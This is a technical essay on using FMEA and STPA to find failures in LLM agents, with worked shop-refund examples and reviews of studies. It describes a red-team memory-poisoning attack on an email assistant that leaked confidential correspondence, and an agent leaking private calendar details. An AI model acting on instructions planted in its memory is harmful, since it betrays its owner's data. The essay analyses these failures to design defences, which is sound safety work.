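In *HaluMem*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) checked the write and update steps directly. They generated long conversations for 20 invented users, with 14,948 facts to remember. They also planted false claims that the assistant made and the user never confirmed, and saving one of these is a premature write.

| Memory system | Facts saved | Unconfirmed claims saved | Updates never made |
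|---|---|---|---|
| MemOS | 74% | 55% | 37% |
| Mem0 | 43% | 43% | 74% |
| Supermemory | 42% | 48% | 82% |
| Memobase | 15% | 19% | 94% |

The system that remembered the most also saved the most unconfirmed claims, so an analyst who looks only for "never" failures may recommend a change that causes more "premature" ones. Wrong updates were rare, at about 1% or less, but Chen and colleagues warn against reading much into this because few facts reached the update step. If a system never saved the user's old job title, it has nothing to update when the user is promoted, so a worksheet would list the missed write as the cause of the missed update. GPT-4o did the scoring, and several of the researchers work at MemTensor, which develops MemOS.

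Memory is harder to keep up to date when changes are implied rather than stated. A customer who mentions the view from a new flat has implied that the old address is out of date. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) contains 400 scenarios of this kind, and the best model tested reached an overall accuracy of 55.2%.

### The email assistant

The memory errors in these failures were all unintended, but *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems*, by Bryan, Severi and colleagues (2025), describes a failure in which someone corrupts the memory deliberately. They wrote it for Microsoft's AI red team, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, and call it a failure mode and effects analysis of present and future agent systems. Its 27 entries combine the team's own findings with reviews inside Microsoft and interviews outside it, according to Microsoft's *New whitepaper outlines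 the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025). One entry is *memory poisoning*, in which an attacker adds content to an agent's memory to influence what the agent does later.

The test case was an email assistant built on GPT-4o. It could answer an email, ignore it or notify its owner, and it chose what to save in its memory. One incoming email contained an instruction, which the assistant saved in its memory. Later, when other people wrote about the subject the instruction mentioned, the assistant sent confidential correspondence to an outsider.

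This happened for 4 of 10 relevant emails. For the other 6, the assistant had replied without consulting its memory. The red team then changed the assistant's standing instructions to encourage it to search its memory before replying. It did so every time, and the attack succeeded for more than 80% of the emails. The success rate is a product:

P(attack succeeds) = P(memory consulted) × P(instruction followed, given that memory is consulted)

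The two factors were 0.4 and 1 at first. After the change, the first was 1 and the second was above 0.8. Ten emails is a very small sample (the 95% confidence interval for 4 out of 10 is 12% to 74%), but the explanation doesn't depend on the exact rates, because the red team could see whether the assistant had searched its memory.

A careful developer might make this change for good reasons. In *When Does Memory Help?* (2026), the agent retrieved the correct current value in 55 episodes but acted on it in only 30 of them. An agent that uses its memory more reliably does its job better, but it is also more likely to act on whatever an attacker has put there.

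### Every operation worked as built

| Operation | What happened | By the design | By the owner's intention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write | The assistant saved an instruction from an incoming email | Correct: it was free to choose what to save | Commission |
| Keep | The store held the entry unchanged | Correct | A value failure in the store |
| Retrieve | Searches returned the entry for emails on its subject | Correct | Correct search, harmful entry |
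| Act | The assistant sent correspondence to the outsider | Correct: it followed its memory | Commission |

The only malfunction in the test was that the assistant tended not to check its memory, and this stopped the attack. As with the Mars lander, the parts met an incomplete specification. It did not include the requirement that an incoming email must not set rules for the assistant.

Guide words find the weak point. An analyst who applies "commission" to the write step will ask what the assistant might save that it shouldn't, and a stranger's instruction is a fairly obvious answer. "Value" leads to the same entry in the store. With either word, however, the analyst could list the cause as "model misjudges what is worth saving" and propose a better prompt, without considering that somebody wrote the email to produce this result.

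"Value" also misses accurate notes from the wrong source. *MemSecBench* (2026) has a category for memories that come from an untrusted source but override a better one, whether or not they are accurate. Suppose the refund agent stores a customer's claim that the shop refunds postage on damaged goods, and this happens to be the policy. A reviewer using "value" would find nothing wrong with the note, because it is true. But the agent now accepts policy from customers, and the next claim may be false. The shop should add "wrong source" to its own prompts.

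Ordinary testing would probably have missed the problem as well, because the assistant went on handling unrelated emails correctly.

### Why accident rates don't apply to an attacker

Suppose the shop's staff inspect 10,000 saved notes and find 2 containing a rule that no employee made. That rate of 0.02% measures how often ordinary customers happen to write something that the agent mistakes for a rule, so it can't be used to estimate the chance that a deliberate attacker succeeds. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success and the attacker sends 50 messages, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%.

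Even the 92% assumes that the attempts are independent, which favours the shop, because an attacker who sees a refusal can change the next message. For the same reason, a filter that stops nine tenths of the accidental cases may do little against an attacker, who is free to use the remaining tenth. *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026), in which Microsoft's red team revises its taxonomy based on a year of attacks on deployed systems, notes that memory poisoning needs only one successful injection, which the agent then carries into later sessions.

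The red team observed memory poisoning "at high frequency" during that year, which is evidence that skilled people can do it when they try. The shop can't infer from this how many people will try. That number depends on what an attacker could gain, and it may change overnight if the shop raises its refund limit.

The single-failure rule doesn't suit attackers either, because an attacker who needs two failures can arrange both.

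### Deliberate causes on the worksheet

The second edition of Microsoft's list adds seven categories. Most describe how an attacker gets in, such as through a compromised plug-in or a false claim of identity, and in FMEA terms these are causes. *AgentDoG* (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, instead classifies the source of a risk, the failure mode and the harm separately. Its sources include hidden instructions in a document and outdated or incomplete information, either of which can lead to the same failure mode.

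An analyst can do the same without a new method by giving each failure mode two cause entries. Here is the refund agent's line for a note containing a refund rule that no employee made.

| Worksheet column | Accidental cause | Deliberate cause |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | The model mistakes a one-off exception for a general rule | A customer writes a message intended to enter the notes as a rule |
| End effect | Some later refunds follow the wrong rule | Refunds go wherever the attacker gains most, up to the payment tool's limit |
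| Evidence of likelihood | Share of such rules in a sample of notes | Who is able to reach the notes, and whether a test attack succeeded |
| Other failures | One at a time, with the usual exceptions | Any combination the attacker could arrange |
| Detection | Staff read a sample of notes | A record of where each note came from, since its text may look normal |
| Compensation | Staff confirm new rules | A program accepts rules only from staff accounts |

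The last row differs because a model that judges whether a note looks legitimate can be misled in the same way as the model that saved it. Bryan and colleagues recommend external authentication or validation for every change to memory, and a check of retrieved entries before the agent acts on them. Microsoft's *Guarding AI memory* (2026) similarly recommends using ordinary software, not instructions to the model, to control who can access which memories. Neither document reports how many attacks these measures stop.

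Staff approval needs its own line if it is listed as a safeguard against a deliberate cause. During the year of attacks on deployed systems, the failure that the red team exploited most consistently was the bypassing of human approval, partly by wearing people down with requests.

The worksheet should also cover the clean-up. Deleting the bad note is not enough if a summary or temporary copy still contains the rule. *MemSecBench* also counts a repair as a failure if it removes legitimate notes along with the harmful one. If the shop recorded each note's source, it could find everything that came from the attacker's message and keep the notes about other customers' bank accounts.

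## Agent tool use analysed by unsafe control actions

The email assistant sent confidential correspondence to an outsider even though its parts worked as built. This is awkward to record in an FMEA, because each worksheet line starts with a failed part. In System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), analysts start with the harm and work back to the decisions that could cause it, whether or not anything is broken. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed the method in the 2000s and published its handbook with John Thomas in 2018.

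### Losses, hazards and control actions

The analyst first lists the *losses*, which are outcomes that the people affected will not accept. For the refund agent, one loss is that the shop loses money. The analyst then lists the *hazards*, which in STPA are states of the whole system that will lead to a loss if conditions outside the system are bad enough. One hazard here is that the refunds ordered for an item exceed what the shop owes. A system can remain in a hazardous state for days before anyone is harmed, which gives people time to notice.

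The next step is to draw the *control structure*, a diagram of who or what controls what. A controller can be a person, a program or a model call. It issues *control actions*, receives *feedback*, and chooses its next action based on its current picture of the thing it controls. For instance, the refund agent's orchestrator instructs the payment tool to send money and gets a receipt as feedback.

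The analyst then looks for *unsafe control actions*, which are actions, or missing actions, that lead to a hazard in some context. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) lists five parts of a full description: the controller, the action, the type of problem, the context and the hazard. In the shop, one unsafe control action is the orchestrator ordering a refund that an employee has already paid by hand, which makes the refunds exceed what the shop owes. The corresponding requirement is that the orchestrator must not order a refund that somebody has already paid.

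The last step is to work out *loss scenarios*, the circumstances that could produce the unsafe action. Falzone and Treynor Sloss (2024), in *The Evolution of SRE at Google*, sort these into four kinds:

- The controller behaves incorrectly.
- The controller gets wrong feedback, or none.
- The action never reaches the thing it should control.
- The controlled thing behaves incorrectly.

The double refund belongs to the second kind, because the orchestrator receives no information about the manual payment. A better prompt for the decision call would not help, but access to the bank's record would.

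Google had an outage of this kind in 2021. One of its programs reduces the computing resources reserved for a service when the service doesn't use them all. The program received a figure that greatly understated a critical service's usage and, as designed, calculated a much smaller allowance. The system delayed the reduction for several weeks so that somebody could object, but it never notified anyone, and the service failed when the reduction took effect.

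An analyst using SHARD could also have found this scenario by applying the guide word "value" to the usage figure. But Google's engineers had put most of their effort into the calculation, and Falzone and Treynor Sloss report that feedback is often less well understood than control. Feedback has its own arrows in a control diagram, which makes it harder to overlook.

### The four types beside the seven conditions

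STPA has four types of unsafe control action. The table compares them with the hardware list.

| Type in STPA | Example from the refund agent | Nearest of the seven conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Not provided | The orchestrator never orders an approved refund | Late, or never |
| Provided when it causes a hazard | It orders an approved refund that an employee has already paid | Other |
| Too early, too late or out of order | It orders a payment before staff approve it | Premature or late; none for wrong order |
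| Stopped too soon or applied too long | It closes the case with the toaster still unpaid | Stuck, for "too long"; none for "too soon" |

The third and fourth types fill two gaps in the earlier analyses. Neither the hardware list nor SHARD has a clear word for messages in the wrong order, and the shop had to add "stops early" to its own prompts. But STPA has no types for "intermittent", "degraded" or "lost", which usually enter the analysis later as causes of an unsafe action. For example, a search that fails intermittently could explain why the orchestrator never ordered a refund.

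The second type is the key addition because it covers actions that are correct in themselves but unsafe in context. In the double refund, the policy allowed the payment, the amount and account were right, and only the situation made the payment unsafe.

The wording of this type can affect what an analyst finds. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) asks whether an action "is provided and causes a hazard", while Falzone and Treynor Sloss describe the type as "an incorrect or inadequate control action". An analyst who looks only for incorrect actions could miss the double refund.

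With the better wording, the analyst still has to think of the right context. Five yes-or-no facts about a case, such as whether staff have already paid or whether the customer has changed accounts, give 32 possible contexts for a single action. "When it causes a hazard" is therefore open-ended in much the same way as "value". But it does direct attention to the action's context, which an analyst who inspects only the output may never examine.

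### A calendar agent that reveals too much

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) applies STPA's steps to an agent that resolves calendar clashes. The agent has three tools: one lists events, one changes an event and one sends an email. In the paper's example, a user adds a private medical appointment at noon, when they already have a work meeting with a colleague, Bob. The agent suggests moving the meeting to three o'clock, and the user agrees. The agent then emails colleagues about the change and reveals details of the appointment.

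All three tools did what the agent told them. The email was accurate and went promptly to people who needed to know the new time. None of the six named hardware conditions leads the analyst to this failure. "Value" does so only if the analyst has already decided that an acceptable email must protect the user's privacy.

Doshi and colleagues identify the people affected, ask what each of them values, and restate each value as a loss. They then derive rules for the agent from two of these losses. The missing email in the second column is inferred from the loss, and the other entries paraphrase their example.

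| Step | Privacy | Timely news |
|---|---|---|
| Person affected | The user | The other people at the event |
| Loss | Private information leaks | They hear about a change too late |
| Behaviour that could cause it | An email includes private information | The agent changes an event and sends no email |
| Requirement | Emails contain only essential details unless the user authorises more | The agent promptly tells all other attendees about every change |
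| Specification | No email contains data that is private to people other than its recipient | Each change is directly followed by one email to every attendee |

Under the privacy specification, only the people attending an event may see its details, so Bob may read about the meeting but not the appointment.

Doshi and colleagues don't work through the four types of unsafe control action. An analyst could do this for the email tool in a few minutes and would find a gap in the specifications. Under "too early", the agent might announce the new time before the calendar accepts it. If the calendar then rejects the change, Bob will turn up at the wrong time. The second specification requires an email after every change but doesn't forbid an email without one, so the agent could mislead Bob while meeting both specifications.

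### From a requirement to an enforceable rule

A model may follow an instruction to include "only essential details", but no program can verify whether it did. The specifications are narrower so that software can enforce them. The first restricts where labelled data may go, and the second restricts the order of tool calls.

Doshi and colleagues propose a program outside the agent that intercepts every tool call and applies four kinds of rule.

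- A *blocklist* stops unacceptable flows, such as private data going into an email.
- A *mustlist* demands certain steps, such as an email to each attendee after a change.
- An *allowlist* lets safe steps proceed without a question to the user, such as the first email to each attendee after a change.
- *Confirmation* makes the user decide doubtful cases, such as whether an email may mention something private.

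The allowlist has a safety purpose too, since people who receive too many requests for approval stop reading them.

The program also needs to know which data is private. Doshi and colleagues propose extending the Model Context Protocol to require labels for what each tool can do, how confidential its data is and whether anyone has verified its output. A label can also be "unsure", which could trigger a question to the user.

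Deciding what counts as derived from private data is difficult. Once the agent has listed the calendar, the appointment is in the model's context and could influence any sentence the model writes afterwards. The most cautious rule they discuss blocks all emails after the agent has listed events. But the agent would normally have to list events to find the clash, so this rule would also block the email to Bob that the mustlist requires. They suggest hiding unrelated events from the model before it writes, or using approved templates. A template with blanks for only the old and new times would probably satisfy both specifications, though the agent could no longer negotiate a time by email.

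So far, the rules have been tested only in a formal model written in Alloy, a language for describing systems in logic. Alloy's analysis program searches every possible sequence of steps, up to a set limit, for one that breaks a rule. Without the protections, it quickly found sequences in which private data ended up in an external email. After the protections were added, it found none, and the agent could still create an event, move it and notify the attendees.

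The test used no language model or real calendar. The guarantee also depends on correct labels, because a rule against sending private data will not stop a private appointment that a tool has wrongly labelled "public". Future work includes building the program to intercept real tool calls, running trials with real tools, and measuring how often users would have to confirm something.

### A safety tool that analysed itself

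In *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) built a tool in which a language model drafts an STPA, then applied STPA to tools of this kind. They call this *meta-STPA*. The controllers were the model, a set of automatic checks, a step that compares the answers of several models, a gate that controls the release of reports, and the engineer on call. Their control actions included flagging errors, reporting disagreement, overriding the gate and distributing the report.

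The study reported six hazards. The last column is this report's own assessment, not the study's, of whether an analyst would find each hazard by applying guide words to single parts.

| Hazard | Likely to appear in a part-by-part list? |
|---|---|
| The tool makes a model call without logging it | Yes, as an omission by the log |
| Somebody alters the system description to steer the analysis | Yes, as a wrong value in the input |
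| The comparison reports total disagreement because the models name the same items differently | Yes, as a wrong value from the comparison |
| Two pieces of an analysis come from different model versions | Probably not; each piece can be sound |
| The tool's written principles change between runs | Probably not; each run can be sound |
| Somebody emails the report while errors are unresolved | Probably not; the checks and the email both work |

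Emailing the report is another correct action in the wrong context. The checks flag the errors as they should, and the email program sends what it receives. The tool therefore blocks PDF and email versions until the errors are gone or the engineer records a reason for an exception. The engineer can still read the faulty report to repair it.

Tetteh and colleagues give examples of such hazards, but they did not carry out an FMEA of the same tool, so they cannot say how many hazards an FMEA would miss.

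They turned the hazards into eight principles for running the tool and wrote another 21 for the content of its analyses. They then had the tool analyse its own design and counted how many principles appeared in the result. With two strong models, the analysis included all 8 of the first set and 18 of the 21 in the second, while with a weaker pair it included 3 and 12. The models apparently had the principles in their instructions, so they could have just repeated them. But in a further test, a version without any principles mentioned the most hazards of this kind, which makes simple repetition less likely.

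The counts are also rough. The scoring program looked for word patterns, and its agreement with a language model judge was low (a kappa of 0.39). Tetteh and colleagues report that an earlier jump to full coverage disappeared when they repeated the test under fixed settings. The results suggest that a strong model can name many of the hazards its designers had in mind, but they can't show that the designers thought of every important one.

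### Safe agents in an unsafe group

The context that makes an agent's action unsafe can consist entirely of other agents doing their jobs. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) makes this argument, stating that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents". The report, from the Australian research organisation Gradient Institute, covers systems whose agents all belong to one organisation.

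Suppose a shop has separate agents for deliveries, complaints and refunds, and each may pay a customer up to £20 without asking staff. A £35 kettle arrives late and dented. The customer writes to all three agents, and each pays £20. Each payment is within the agent's limit, but the total is £60, which is £25 more than the price of the kettle.

Each agent limits its own payment to £20, so three agents could pay up to £60 in total, but the shop needs the total to be at most £35. The shop could lower each limit to £11, which would keep the total below £35 but prevent any single agent from paying a deserved £20. Alternatively, it could keep a shared total for each order and make every agent reserve an amount before paying. If agents only read the total, two could read it at the same moment and together overpay.

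An FMEA can also find this failure if the analyst treats total compensation as an output of the whole system and applies the guide word "value" to it. The argument is therefore a stronger objection to analyses that stop at the individual agents than to FMEA itself. The safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf has proposed STPA for AI systems for a similar reason, to analyse what emerges when their parts interact.

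Reid and colleagues describe six failure modes of groups. Two are familiar from the refund agent and its messages: agents built on similar models fail together, and communication between agents breaks down. The other four are harder to assign to a single part:

- One agent's errors spread through the group and grow.
- Agents agree with one another's mistakes instead of judging independently.
- An agent makes wrong assumptions about what another agent knows or wants.
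- Each agent pursues its own objective sensibly, but the joint result is poor.

They don't rank these by severity, and they concentrate on unreliable agents more than on deceptive ones.

### Guide phrases and the control diagram

An analyst using STPA still works from prompts. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (Hong, Timperley and Kästner, 2025) expands the four types into a checklist of six: absent, incorrect, mistimed, in the wrong sequence, prolonged, and stopped early. Tetteh and colleagues' tool creates a blank for every combination of controller, action and type, and the model must fill each blank or explain why the combination doesn't apply. The result is a grid like the refund agent's 63 prompts, but built from actions instead of parts.

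The grid can include only what the analyst has drawn in the control diagram. An analyst who forgot that employees sometimes pay refunds by hand would leave this out of the diagram, as in the refund worksheet, and would probably miss the double refund again.

Drawing a good diagram is also hard to learn. Holthaus reports in *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google* that a two-day workshop was too short to teach it well. Participants struggled to choose the right level of detail, and the instructors had to learn about seven completely different systems before they could give useful feedback. Diagrams of Google's systems typically have 10 to 15 boxes, but smaller ones can also be useful. One with four boxes immediately showed that a controller lacked the feedback it needed for its decisions. Google later ran a three-day workshop on the whole method, but most attendees did not go on to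 try STPA on their own systems.

A thorough analysis can also produce more than people can easily read. Hong and colleagues used GPT-4o to help analyse a simple program that recommends walking trails. They identified 20 stakeholder groups, 145 losses and 1,159 hazards, then merged the hazards into 50 with the model's help. Analysing all the losses took a few minutes and cost less than two dollars, so the main constraint is the time people need to decide which hazards matter.

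### FMEA and STPA on the same systems

*A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015) compared STPA, FMEA and fault trees. Twenty-one students, in three groups of seven, had to find software safety requirements for three systems: train doors, anti-lock brakes and a collision warning system for aircraft. Each group used every method once, on a different system each time.

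| Average result | STPA | FMEA | Fault trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all requirements reported | 44.3% | 32.6% | 23.1% |
| Share of requirement types covered | 70% | 60% | 30% |
| Minutes taken | 116 | 94 | 88 |

Students using STPA reported about 36% more requirements than those using FMEA but took about 23% longer, so they reported roughly 10% more per minute. The STPA groups may also have run out of time, because they took 116 minutes on average in two-hour sessions.

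The first row adds up to exactly 100%, so either no requirement appeared on two lists, or Abdulkhaleq and Wagner counted a requirement once for each list it appeared on. We therefore can't tell from the shares how many requirements only one method could find. The comparison is also based on nine group sessions by students with little experience of safety analysis. The requirement types came partly from Leveson's own classification of control flaws, which may have favoured STPA.

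A comparison by more experienced analysts found less difference between the methods. In *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017) examined a system that warns a driver of a collision and brakes if the driver doesn't respond. One researcher had already carried out the STPA, and another did the FMEA without reviewing the STPA results. They then separated the hazards that both methods had found from those that only one had found, and concluded that the methods gave similar results. Both analyses took about the same time, although nobody measured it precisely. Because only one analyst used each method, differences between the lists of hazards could have come from the analysts rather than the methods.

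Sulaman and colleagues point out that many of the earlier favourable comparisons came from people involved in developing STPA. In one of these, on a procedure for aircraft changing altitude over oceans, STPA led to 19 safety requirements that were missing from both official analyses. This is weak evidence that STPA is better than FMEA, because a second team using any method might have added some requirements to a finished analysis.

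### What STPA costs in practice

According to Mylius, two engineers working part-time for five months on Google's first trial of STPA identified defects whose discovery at the design stage "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". If part-time meant half their hours, the trial took five months of one engineer's work, which probably cost little compared with four major incidents at Google. But the estimate is Google's own, and hindsight makes it easier to see how an analysis would have prevented an incident.

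Falzone and Treynor Sloss later put the effort at "engineer-weeks" per analysis and reported that engineers had found hundreds of scenarios before they caused an outage. They don't say how many of those the same engineers would have found with another method.

*STPA for Program Management* (2025) describes a much smaller analysis, in which two facilitators and the owner of a training programme at Google met for about an hour a week over four months, about 50 hours in total. The presentation describes the result as accurate but not exhaustive.

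The shop could start even smaller, since analysts can apply STPA to the most serious losses first. Its agent has one action that moves money. Applying the four types to that action and listing the situations in which an otherwise correct payment would be wrong would take an afternoon. If somebody from customer service took part, the worksheet would also include the employee who pays refunds by hand.

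## An audit pipeline whose failures were ranked by severity

The refund agent has five parts and four interfaces. With ten prompts for each, its worksheet could easily run to 90 lines, and the shop can't repair everything at once. The criticality step of a FMECA ranks the lines by how severe each failure is and how often it is likely to happen.

### The military formula

The Department of Defense gave this formula for the criticality of a failure mode:

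C = β × α × λ × t

- λ is the *failure rate*: how often the part fails in any way, per hour or per operating cycle. For a model call, one call is one cycle.
- α is the *failure mode ratio*: the share of those failures that take this particular form.
- β is the *failure effect probability*: the chance that this failure mode, once it happens, has an effect of the severity in question.
- t is the operating time, in hours or cycles.

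The result is the expected number of failures of that severity. For hardware, an engineer can often look up the inputs. The Reliability Analysis Center gives the example of a transistor for which 57% of failures are current leaks, 34% are breakdowns at too low a voltage and 9% are lost connections. If the transistor has 0.12345 failures per million hours in total, about 0.07 of them are leaks.

The shop would have to supply its own figures. Suppose that the refund agent's reading call makes an error in 2% of calls, and that a quarter of those errors are wrong order numbers. Most wrong numbers match no order and do no harm, but one in ten belongs to another customer, who then receives the money. The shop classes any such payment as critical. For 10,000 calls, the formula gives:

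0.1 × 0.25 × 0.02 per call × 10,000 calls = 5 expected critical failures

In other words, 200 errors include 50 wrong order numbers, and 5 of those send money to a stranger.

A rarer failure mode can matter just as much. Suppose another 5% of the errors come from messages where the customer forwarded a friend's order confirmation, and the call copies the friend's order number. That number always belongs to a real order, so perhaps half of these errors result in the friend being paid. The formula gives 0.5 × 0.05 × 0.02 × 10,000, which is also 5, so the reading call's total criticality for this severity class is 10. Analysts add up failure modes only within a severity class, so a hundred minor failures never outweigh a critical one.

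β is usually the least certain input because it is the analyst's judgement. The Department of Defense suggested a value of 1 for an actual loss, between 0.1 and 1 for a probable loss, up to 0.1 for a possible loss, and 0 for no effect. For the 50 wrong order numbers, a "possible" loss would give up to 5 critical failures, and a "probable" loss would give between 5 and 50. The department accepted that criticality numbers rest on subjective judgements and wanted analysts to use them only as "indicators of relative priorities".

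Analysts without failure rates can rate each failure mode's likelihood on five levels, from "frequent" to "extremely unlikely". A failure mode is frequent if it accounts for more than 20% of the part's overall probability of failure. The Reliability Analysis Center calls this definition incorrect, because an analyst without failure rates doesn't know the overall probability. A share would also be misleading. Wrong order numbers make up 25% of the reading call's errors, so they would count as frequent whether the call fails once in 50 times or once in 50,000. The analyst therefore has to define levels that suit the system.

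The last step is to plot the failure modes on a *criticality matrix*, with severity on one axis and likelihood or criticality on the other. The failure modes nearest the corner where both are high rank first.

### The risk priority number

Car makers used a simpler score for many years. The analyst rates a failure's severity, occurrence and detection from 1 to 10 and multiplies the three ratings to get the *risk priority number* (RPN). A high detection rating means the failure is hard to detect.

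Multiplying a failure's ratings for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection can put failures in the wrong order. A failure with the worst possible severity that is rare and easy to detect might have ratings of 10, 2 and 2, for a score of 40. A moderate failure with three ratings of 4 scores 64, so a team working down the list would deal with it first.

Multiplying the ratings is the problem, because they are only ranks. According to an article in the trade magazine Quality Digest, multiplying and dividing make sense only on a scale with even steps and a true zero, which is why 80°F is not "a third hotter" than 60°F. On one traditional occurrence scale, a rating of 4 means one failure in 2,000 and a rating of 8 means one in 8, so the rating doubles while the failure rate rises 250-fold. Many different failures also get the same score. For example, 21 combinations of ratings multiply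 to 80, with severities from 1 to 10.

According to Quality Digest (2020), car makers' older practice included a partial safeguard, which required attention to any failure with a severity of 9 or 10, whatever its score. The failure rated 10, 2 and 2 would therefore have received attention, but the rule would not have covered one rated 8, 2 and 2, which scores only 32.

In June 2019, the American and German car industry associations published a joint handbook that replaced the RPN with an *action priority* (AIAG, 2019). The team still gives three ratings but looks up the result in a table, which rates each of the 1,000 combinations high, medium or low (Gray, 2019, *AIAG & VDA FMEA Handbook*, slides from the American association). Severity has the most weight, then occurrence, then detection. According to Bioprocess Online's *Is It Time To Say Goodbye To FMEA Risk Priority Number (RPN)*, the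 team must find a way to better prevent or detect a high-priority failure, and should do so for a medium-priority one.

The table avoids the faulty arithmetic, but the ratings are still judgements. It gives detection the least weight, which may suit a factory better than an agent, because many of the refund agent's failures are silent and a mistake of moderate severity can repeat in thousands of cases before anyone notices. The shop can allow for this by rating the severity of the total loss up to the point when someone is likely to discover the mistake, as it did when it classed wrong refunds totalling more than £5,000 across 10,000 cases as critical.

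### 10,453 findings from an audit system

Analysts normally rank failures before a system runs. Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, used severity levels to sort the alarms from an agent system that was already running. The system, an early version of an assistant for auditors, did part of a procedure that checks, among other things, whether a company has left bills out of its accounts.

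The test data covered 120 fictional manufacturers, each with ten documents such as invoices, purchase orders and bank statements. For 100 of the manufacturers, the researchers ran the system once on clean documents and once on a version with a single planted error, such as a wrong total or a date out of sequence. The other 20 had only a clean run, for a total of 220 runs.

The researchers deliberately chose a system with two known defects. It treated every document as an invoice, and the step that should compare documents received nothing to compare. The system reported no errors, so it missed all 100 planted ones.

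Eight monitors, all fixed rules or statistical checks, examined the records of each run and produced 10,453 findings. Boston and colleagues adapted their severity levels from MIL-STD-882E, a US military standard for system safety.

| Level | Meaning | Intended response | Findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, catastrophic | Compromises the whole process | Stop automated processing and escalate | 0 |
| 2, critical | Seriously wrong results, or significant findings missed | A person reviews the case before anyone relies on it | 243 |
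| 3, marginal | Degraded but usable results | Periodic sampling | 10,210 |
| 4, negligible | Little effect on operations | Automatic handling, or none for now | 0 |

In the experiment, level 3 findings went to automated tracking and level 2 findings went to human reviewers. The reviewers would therefore have received 243 findings instead of 10,453, a 43-fold reduction.

### What the reviewers would have received

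A fault in the test equipment produced 220 of the 243 findings. One monitor compared the number of documents in each set with the number the system processed. The simulator had counted hidden files created by macOS, so the monitor checked for 20 documents when there were only ten, and it raised an alarm in every run. Boston and colleagues disclose this in a footnote, but in their discussion they describe the same alarms as evidence that documents were lost between two stages.

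The other 23 findings marked runs in which the system extracted unusually little information from the documents, with scores more than two standard deviations below the other runs. If the scores followed a normal distribution, about 5 of the 220 runs would fall that low by chance. Boston and colleagues don't report investigating these 23 runs, so it is unclear how many would have led a reviewer to a real fault. They calculate that the reduction rises to 445-fold without the false alarms, but this is useful only if people still receive the right findings.

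The most important finding was ranked too low. One monitor detected that the system was extracting invoice fields from documents that weren't invoices, and it produced 10,057 findings, all at level 3. Boston and colleagues had given each monitor a severity level in advance, so a finding's severity depended mostly on which monitor raised it. By their own definitions, a defect that helps cause an audit system to miss every planted error should be at level 2 or more severe. An analyst doing an FMEA would assign the severity only after tracing the failure to its end effect, and would probably have noticed the mistake.

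Boston and colleagues advise developers to start monitoring early because the first defect monitoring finds is the most important one to fix, but their routing would have left that defect in an automated log. Grouping the findings by monitor would have worked better than filtering them. Only six of the eight monitors produced findings, so a reviewer would have had six lines to read, one per monitor.

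The study is also only a partial test of criticality ranking. The full design combines severity with probability and exposure (how much of the system a failure affects and for how long). The experiment used severity alone because Boston and colleagues thought the other two need data from a system in real use. Four of the five researchers work at Reins AI, which works on agent reliability and so has an interest in the advice to monitor early.

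### The planted errors that made no difference

The monitors produced the same pattern of findings whether or not the documents contained an error. Boston and colleagues conclude that the system's defects masked the planted errors. This is plausible, because a system that reads every document in the wrong format will produce the same alarms whatever the documents contain.

But they didn't repeat the test on a repaired system, so the monitors might have missed the planted errors anyway. The monitors measured things like how much information the system extracted, how confident it was and how long each stage took. An invoice with a wrong total could look normal on all three measures. The wrong total is a value failure, and someone has to check the content to find it.

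Boston and colleagues also propose using the variation between runs to distinguish kinds of fault when the right answers are unknown. They divide the standard deviation of the number of findings per run by the mean. The result is 0.02 for the invoice-format findings, which were nearly constant, and 1.25 for the two monitors that compared runs, which averaged 0.44 findings per run. They interpret the high figure as a sign of variable behaviour in the system, but any rare event will have a high figure. Events that happen at random, 0.44 times per run on average, would give about 1.5. The false alarms about missing documents gave exactly 0, so a constant alarm is a good reason to check the monitor first.

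### Khlaaf's objection

In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023), the safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf doubts that FMEA suits AI systems at all. She argues that the method assumes random failures, like those of electronic components, which fail for physical reasons such as radiation and at rates engineers have measured. Software failures are systematic, because each fault remains until somebody changes the design. In her view, treating them as random is technically infeasible and does not help engineers find the design mistakes behind them. Learned models are harder still, because their design determines how they learn but not what they learn.

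Her other argument is that an analysis of parts leaves out failures that emerge only from the system as a whole.

The argument about rates is mainly an objection to the criticality formula, since an analyst can list failure modes, trace their effects and assign severities without knowing any rate. The Reliability Analysis Center includes software specifications among the materials for a functional FMEA, and asks for approximate failure rates only if a criticality analysis is to follow. Lutz and Woodhouse applied software FMEA to the requirements of spacecraft software, although Khlaaf suggests in a footnote that the term usually refers to low-level work on programmable controllers and chips. Without rates, though, the analyst can rank failures only by severity and a judgement of likelihood, and the audit study shows how poor a ranking by severity alone can be.

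The argument about parts is harder to answer, but an analyst can partly answer it by listing outputs of the whole system as items, such as the total compensation paid by three separate agents. The disagreement is also narrower than it first appears, because Khlaaf accepts that FMEA has a place within a wider framework that covers the system's behaviour.

For that wider framework, Khlaaf recommends MIL-STD-882E, in which analysts start from hazards and rate each by severity and probability. Boston and colleagues took their severity levels from the same standard, but the levels alone did not give them a view of the whole system. Khlaaf's method has the same difficulty with rates, because she concedes that engineers cannot quantify the new kinds of failure in AI systems as they have for control equipment.

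She also proposes that developers state the conditions a system is meant for, including its application and users, and assess the risks within those conditions. Stating the conditions is also useful for error rates, because a rate measured under one set of conditions may not hold under another.

### Whether a model call has a failure rate

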